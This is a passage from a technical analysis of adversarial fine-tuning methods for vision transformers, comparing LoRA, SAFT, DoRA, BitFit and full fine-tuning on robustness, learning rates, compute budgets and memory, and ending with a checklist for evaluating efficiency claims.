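The starting networks probably explain part of the gap. Before adversarial training, Wang and colleagues' ViT-B was the least accurate network, and their Swin-B had 87.26% accuracy, compared with 97.88% for Yuan and colleagues' Swin-B. After full adversarial fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues' Swin-B was also 10.7 points less accurate under AutoAttack. Both groups started from ImageNet weights, but Wang and colleagues changed the patch size to suit 32-pixel images, and how well a pretrained network performs after such a change depends on how the change is made.

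A weaker training attack could also contribute, since it would raise clean accuracy and lower robustness, which is the pattern in the ViT-B results. It is impossible to tell whether it did without knowing the number of attack steps. Model names are also an unreliable guide to size, since Yuan and colleagues' "ViT-S" has 47.3 million parameters and Wang and colleagues' has 21.4 million.

Absolute accuracies therefore can't be compared across these papers. For example, FullLoRA's 46.97 and SAFT's 41.61 don't show that FullLoRA is better. Comparisons within a paper are safer, and in all three papers full fine-tuning was more robust than LoRA, by 3.1, 1.3 and 2.5 points.

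FullLoRA's robustness advantage over LoRA varies between papers. It was 1.8 points in the paper that introduced FullLoRA, 0.4 in Wang and colleagues' runs and slightly below zero in Lv and colleagues'. Its gain in clean accuracy over full fine-tuning is also doubtful. With Lv and colleagues' settings, full fine-tuning reached 87.22% on clean images, as high as FullLoRA in the original paper, and was 1.6 points more robust. The trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness on CIFAR-10 may come from poorly chosen settings for the full fine-tuning baseline.

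### Why LoRA collapsed on TinyImageNet in one paper

On TinyImageNet, LoRA reached 4.89% accuracy under AutoAttack in Wang and colleagues' runs and 18.42% in Yuan and colleagues'. Wang and colleagues attribute their result to LoRA's low rank, which they think becomes inadequate as a task moves away from the pretraining data. But both groups used rank 32 with about 4.7 million parameters on ViT-B, so rank alone can't explain the gap. TinyImageNet also consists of downscaled ImageNet pictures, so it is a poor example of data far from ImageNet.

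Image resolution probably doesn't explain the discrepancy. Yuan and colleagues write that their TinyImageNet images were 224 pixels wide, whereas Wang and colleagues used 64, but the running times suggest that Yuan and colleagues also used about 65 tokens per image. For every thousand training images, full fine-tuning took 0.65 GPU-hours on Imagenette and ImageNet, but only 0.23 on TinyImageNet, nearly the same as on CIFAR-10.

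That leaves the learning rate as the largest known difference. Yuan and colleagues trained LoRA with a learning rate of 5, which was 50 times their rate for full fine-tuning, while Wang and colleagues used 0.04 for everything.

LoRA needs a higher rate with SGD because of how it starts. Many implementations multiply the module's output by a constant s, so the layer computes Wx + sBAx. B is zero at first, so A has no gradient and only B moves. With learning rate η, the first step changes the layer's overall weight matrix by

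$$\Delta W = -\eta\, s^2\, g x^\top A^\top A$$

whereas full fine-tuning would change it by −ηgxᵀ. If the entries of A are random with variance σ², AᵀA is on average rσ² times the identity matrix. The PEFT library's default variance is 1/(3k) for a layer with k inputs. For k = 768, r = 32 and s = 1, this makes rσ² equal to 1/72. To a first approximation, LoRA's first step lowers the loss by 1/72 as much as a full fine-tuning step at the same learning rate. The difference shrinks once B has grown, but a 50-fold higher rate is about what the formula calls for.

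The accuracies also suggest undertraining. LoRA's clean accuracy in Wang and colleagues' run was 55.53%, higher than SAFT's, so the network had learned to classify the images, but it had gained very little robustness.

Lv and colleagues' results are evidence against this explanation, because they used the same rate of 0.1 for LoRA and full fine-tuning, and LoRA did well on CIFAR-10. A larger s could reconcile their results with the explanation, since s is squared in the formula and a value of 8.5 would cancel the factor of 72. Retraining Wang and colleagues' LoRA at several higher rates would show whether the explanation is right. Until someone does this, the TinyImageNet result is weak evidence that low-rank updates can't make a network robust.

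The same doubt applies to DoRA, a LoRA variant that trains the length and direction of the weights separately. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, DoRA scored 40.29% under AutoAttack, 1.7 points more than LoRA. In *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), Lee, Ko and colleagues tuned LoRA and nine variants, including DoRA, on language tasks without adversarial attacks. Each method had its own best learning rate, and the methods' best scores were within 1% to 2% of one another.

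Better tuning probably wouldn't eliminate LoRA's disadvantage. When Ma gave each method its own learning rate, the gap in test loss between LoRA at rank 128 and full training of the same layers narrowed from at least 0.084 at a shared rate to 0.062. Yuan and colleagues also set LoRA's learning rate separately, and LoRA still trailed full fine-tuning on every dataset.

### Costs outside the training step

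Time per step doesn't include the runs used to choose the settings. Lee and colleagues found that 46 of 64 papers on LoRA methods reported results at a fixed learning rate. Skipping the learning-rate search hurts LoRA more than full fine-tuning. In experiments with classifiers for unsafe prompts in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), LoRA scored 3.4 points lower at its preset learning rate than at its best one, while full fine-tuning scored 0.2 points lower.

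Searches use a lot of compute compared with what freezing saves. Small modules at every depth save one unit of compute per training step, and a trial run with them takes 2K + 2 units per step. One extra full-length trial therefore uses up the savings of 2K + 2 later runs, or 22 runs with PGD-10, 16 with PGD-7 and 4 with FGSM. Running trials for 4 epochs instead of 40 cuts this to a tenth, provided the best learning rate can be identified that early.

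SAFT's selection takes an epoch of full adversarial training, which is about seven minutes in Wang and colleagues' setup. This raises the total from 4.84 to 4.96 hours, compared with 4.86 hours for full fine-tuning. The extra epoch adds little time, but SAFT doesn't save enough time elsewhere to offset it.

Slow convergence can add far more compute than small modules save. With K PGD steps, training small modules uses more compute than full fine-tuning if the run is longer by more than a fraction 1/(2K + 2). For PGD-7 and a 40-epoch full fine-tuning run, the limit is 2.5 extra epochs. On the Flowers dataset, Zhao and Bagchi's adapters needed 40 epochs instead of 20, which doubled their training time. The two suspect that the training set is too small for layers trained from scratch.

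| Swin-B on Flowers, PGD-7, ε = 8 | Minutes | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 33.9 | 43.1% |
| BitFit | 32.6 | 45.6% |
| Adapters | 66.6 | 44.6% |
| Linear probing | 30.2 | 32.8% |

With a limit of 34 minutes, BitFit is the best choice, and adapters exceed the limit. BitFit's lead over full fine-tuning is small for a test on 1,000 images, but it performs no worse. These backbones were already robust before fine-tuning, which favors small updates, so the ranking may not hold for ordinary backbones.

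If a faster method reduces robustness, the loss is hard to recover by using the saved time for more epochs. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), doubling a CIFAR-10 run from 200 to 400 epochs lowered robust accuracy by 0.64 points. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that extra compute helps adversarial training less than ordinary training.

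### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose we have 4.4 hours on an RTX 3090 to make an ordinary ViT-B robust on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. At the corrected speed of Yuan and colleagues' runs, that is enough time for 40 epochs at 13 units per training step. The LoRA rows below assume rank 32, LoRA weights merged into the base weights for the attack, and modules that run as fast as their arithmetic allows.

| Choice | Units per step | Epochs within the budget |
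|---|---|---|
| All weights, PGD-2 | 7 | 74 |
| All weights, PGD-5 | 13 | 40 |
| LoRA, PGD-5 | 12.2 | 42 |
| LoRA, PGD-10 | 22.2 | 23 |
| SAFT, PGD-5 | 13 | 39, plus the selection epoch |

LoRA doesn't save enough compute for a longer attack. Freezing the backbone saves one unit per training step, but each additional attack step takes two. LoRA with PGD-10 has to stop after 23 epochs to stay within the budget.

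How many attack steps are worth running depends on the data. When Ghiasvand and colleagues trained CLIP with LoRA, going from two steps to six raised PGD accuracy by 1.6 points on ImageNet but by 21 points on DTD, a texture dataset. Their PGD test was probably weak, so the difference between the datasets is more useful than the exact figures.

No published experiment compares all five rows, so the choice must rely on indirect evidence. Full fine-tuning with PGD-5 is the best starting point. It was more robust than LoRA in all three papers, and the time LoRA saves is enough for only two more epochs. SAFT is nearly as good a choice, and a better one if memory is slightly short.

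Training all weights with PGD-2 is the alternative that takes less compute. Forty epochs take 2.4 hours, and most of the remaining time is better used for a second run at another learning rate than for 34 more epochs.

With 6.2 GiB of memory available, LoRA and SAFT would fit, but Wang and colleagues' full fine-tuning run, which needs 6.551 GiB, would not. Splitting each batch into two groups of 64 would reduce full fine-tuning's memory use to about 3.8 GiB with no extra arithmetic, so even this memory limit doesn't justify accepting lower robustness.

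Full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter language model with Adam doesn't fit on one 80 GB GPU at any batch size, because it needs 128 GB even before activations. LoRA is the practical choice in this setting, and the useful comparison is with other methods that fit.

### A checklist for efficiency claims

1. Hardware. Did every method run on the same type of GPU, with the same numerical precision? Small modules may be slow on one GPU and tolerable on another.
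2. Attack steps. Without K, there is no way to know how large a saving is possible.
3. Batch size. It largely determines how much of the memory is activations. If the paper omits it, divide the total time by the number of epochs and the time per step to get the steps per epoch.
4. Attack gradient. Does the attack compute only the input gradient? If it also computes weight gradients, full fine-tuning looks slower than it needs to be.
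5. Learning rates. Did each method get its own search, and does the reported time include it?
6. Epochs to convergence. Compare whole runs, including any selection epoch, instead of steps.
7. Peak memory. It should cover the entire run, and the baseline should have had the chance to use smaller batches or checkpointing.
8. Evaluation attack. Look for AutoAttack at the same ε on the final network, with clean accuracy beside it and some measure of the spread between runs.

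The three main sources of timings for vision models each leave something out:

| | Yuan and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Zhao and Bagchi |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | RTX 3090 | RTX 4090 | A100 |
| Training attack | PGD-10 | PGD, steps not stated | PGD-7 and FGSM |
| Batch size | not stated | 128, from the timings | 128 |
| Attack gradient, judging by the timings | probably includes weight gradients | unclear | input only |
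| Learning rate | set per method | shared | tuned per setting |
| Epochs | 40 | 40, plus one for SAFT's selection | 20 or 40 |
| Peak memory | not reported | reported | not reported |
| Main test | AutoAttack | AutoAttack | PGD-10, with AutoAttack on two datasets |
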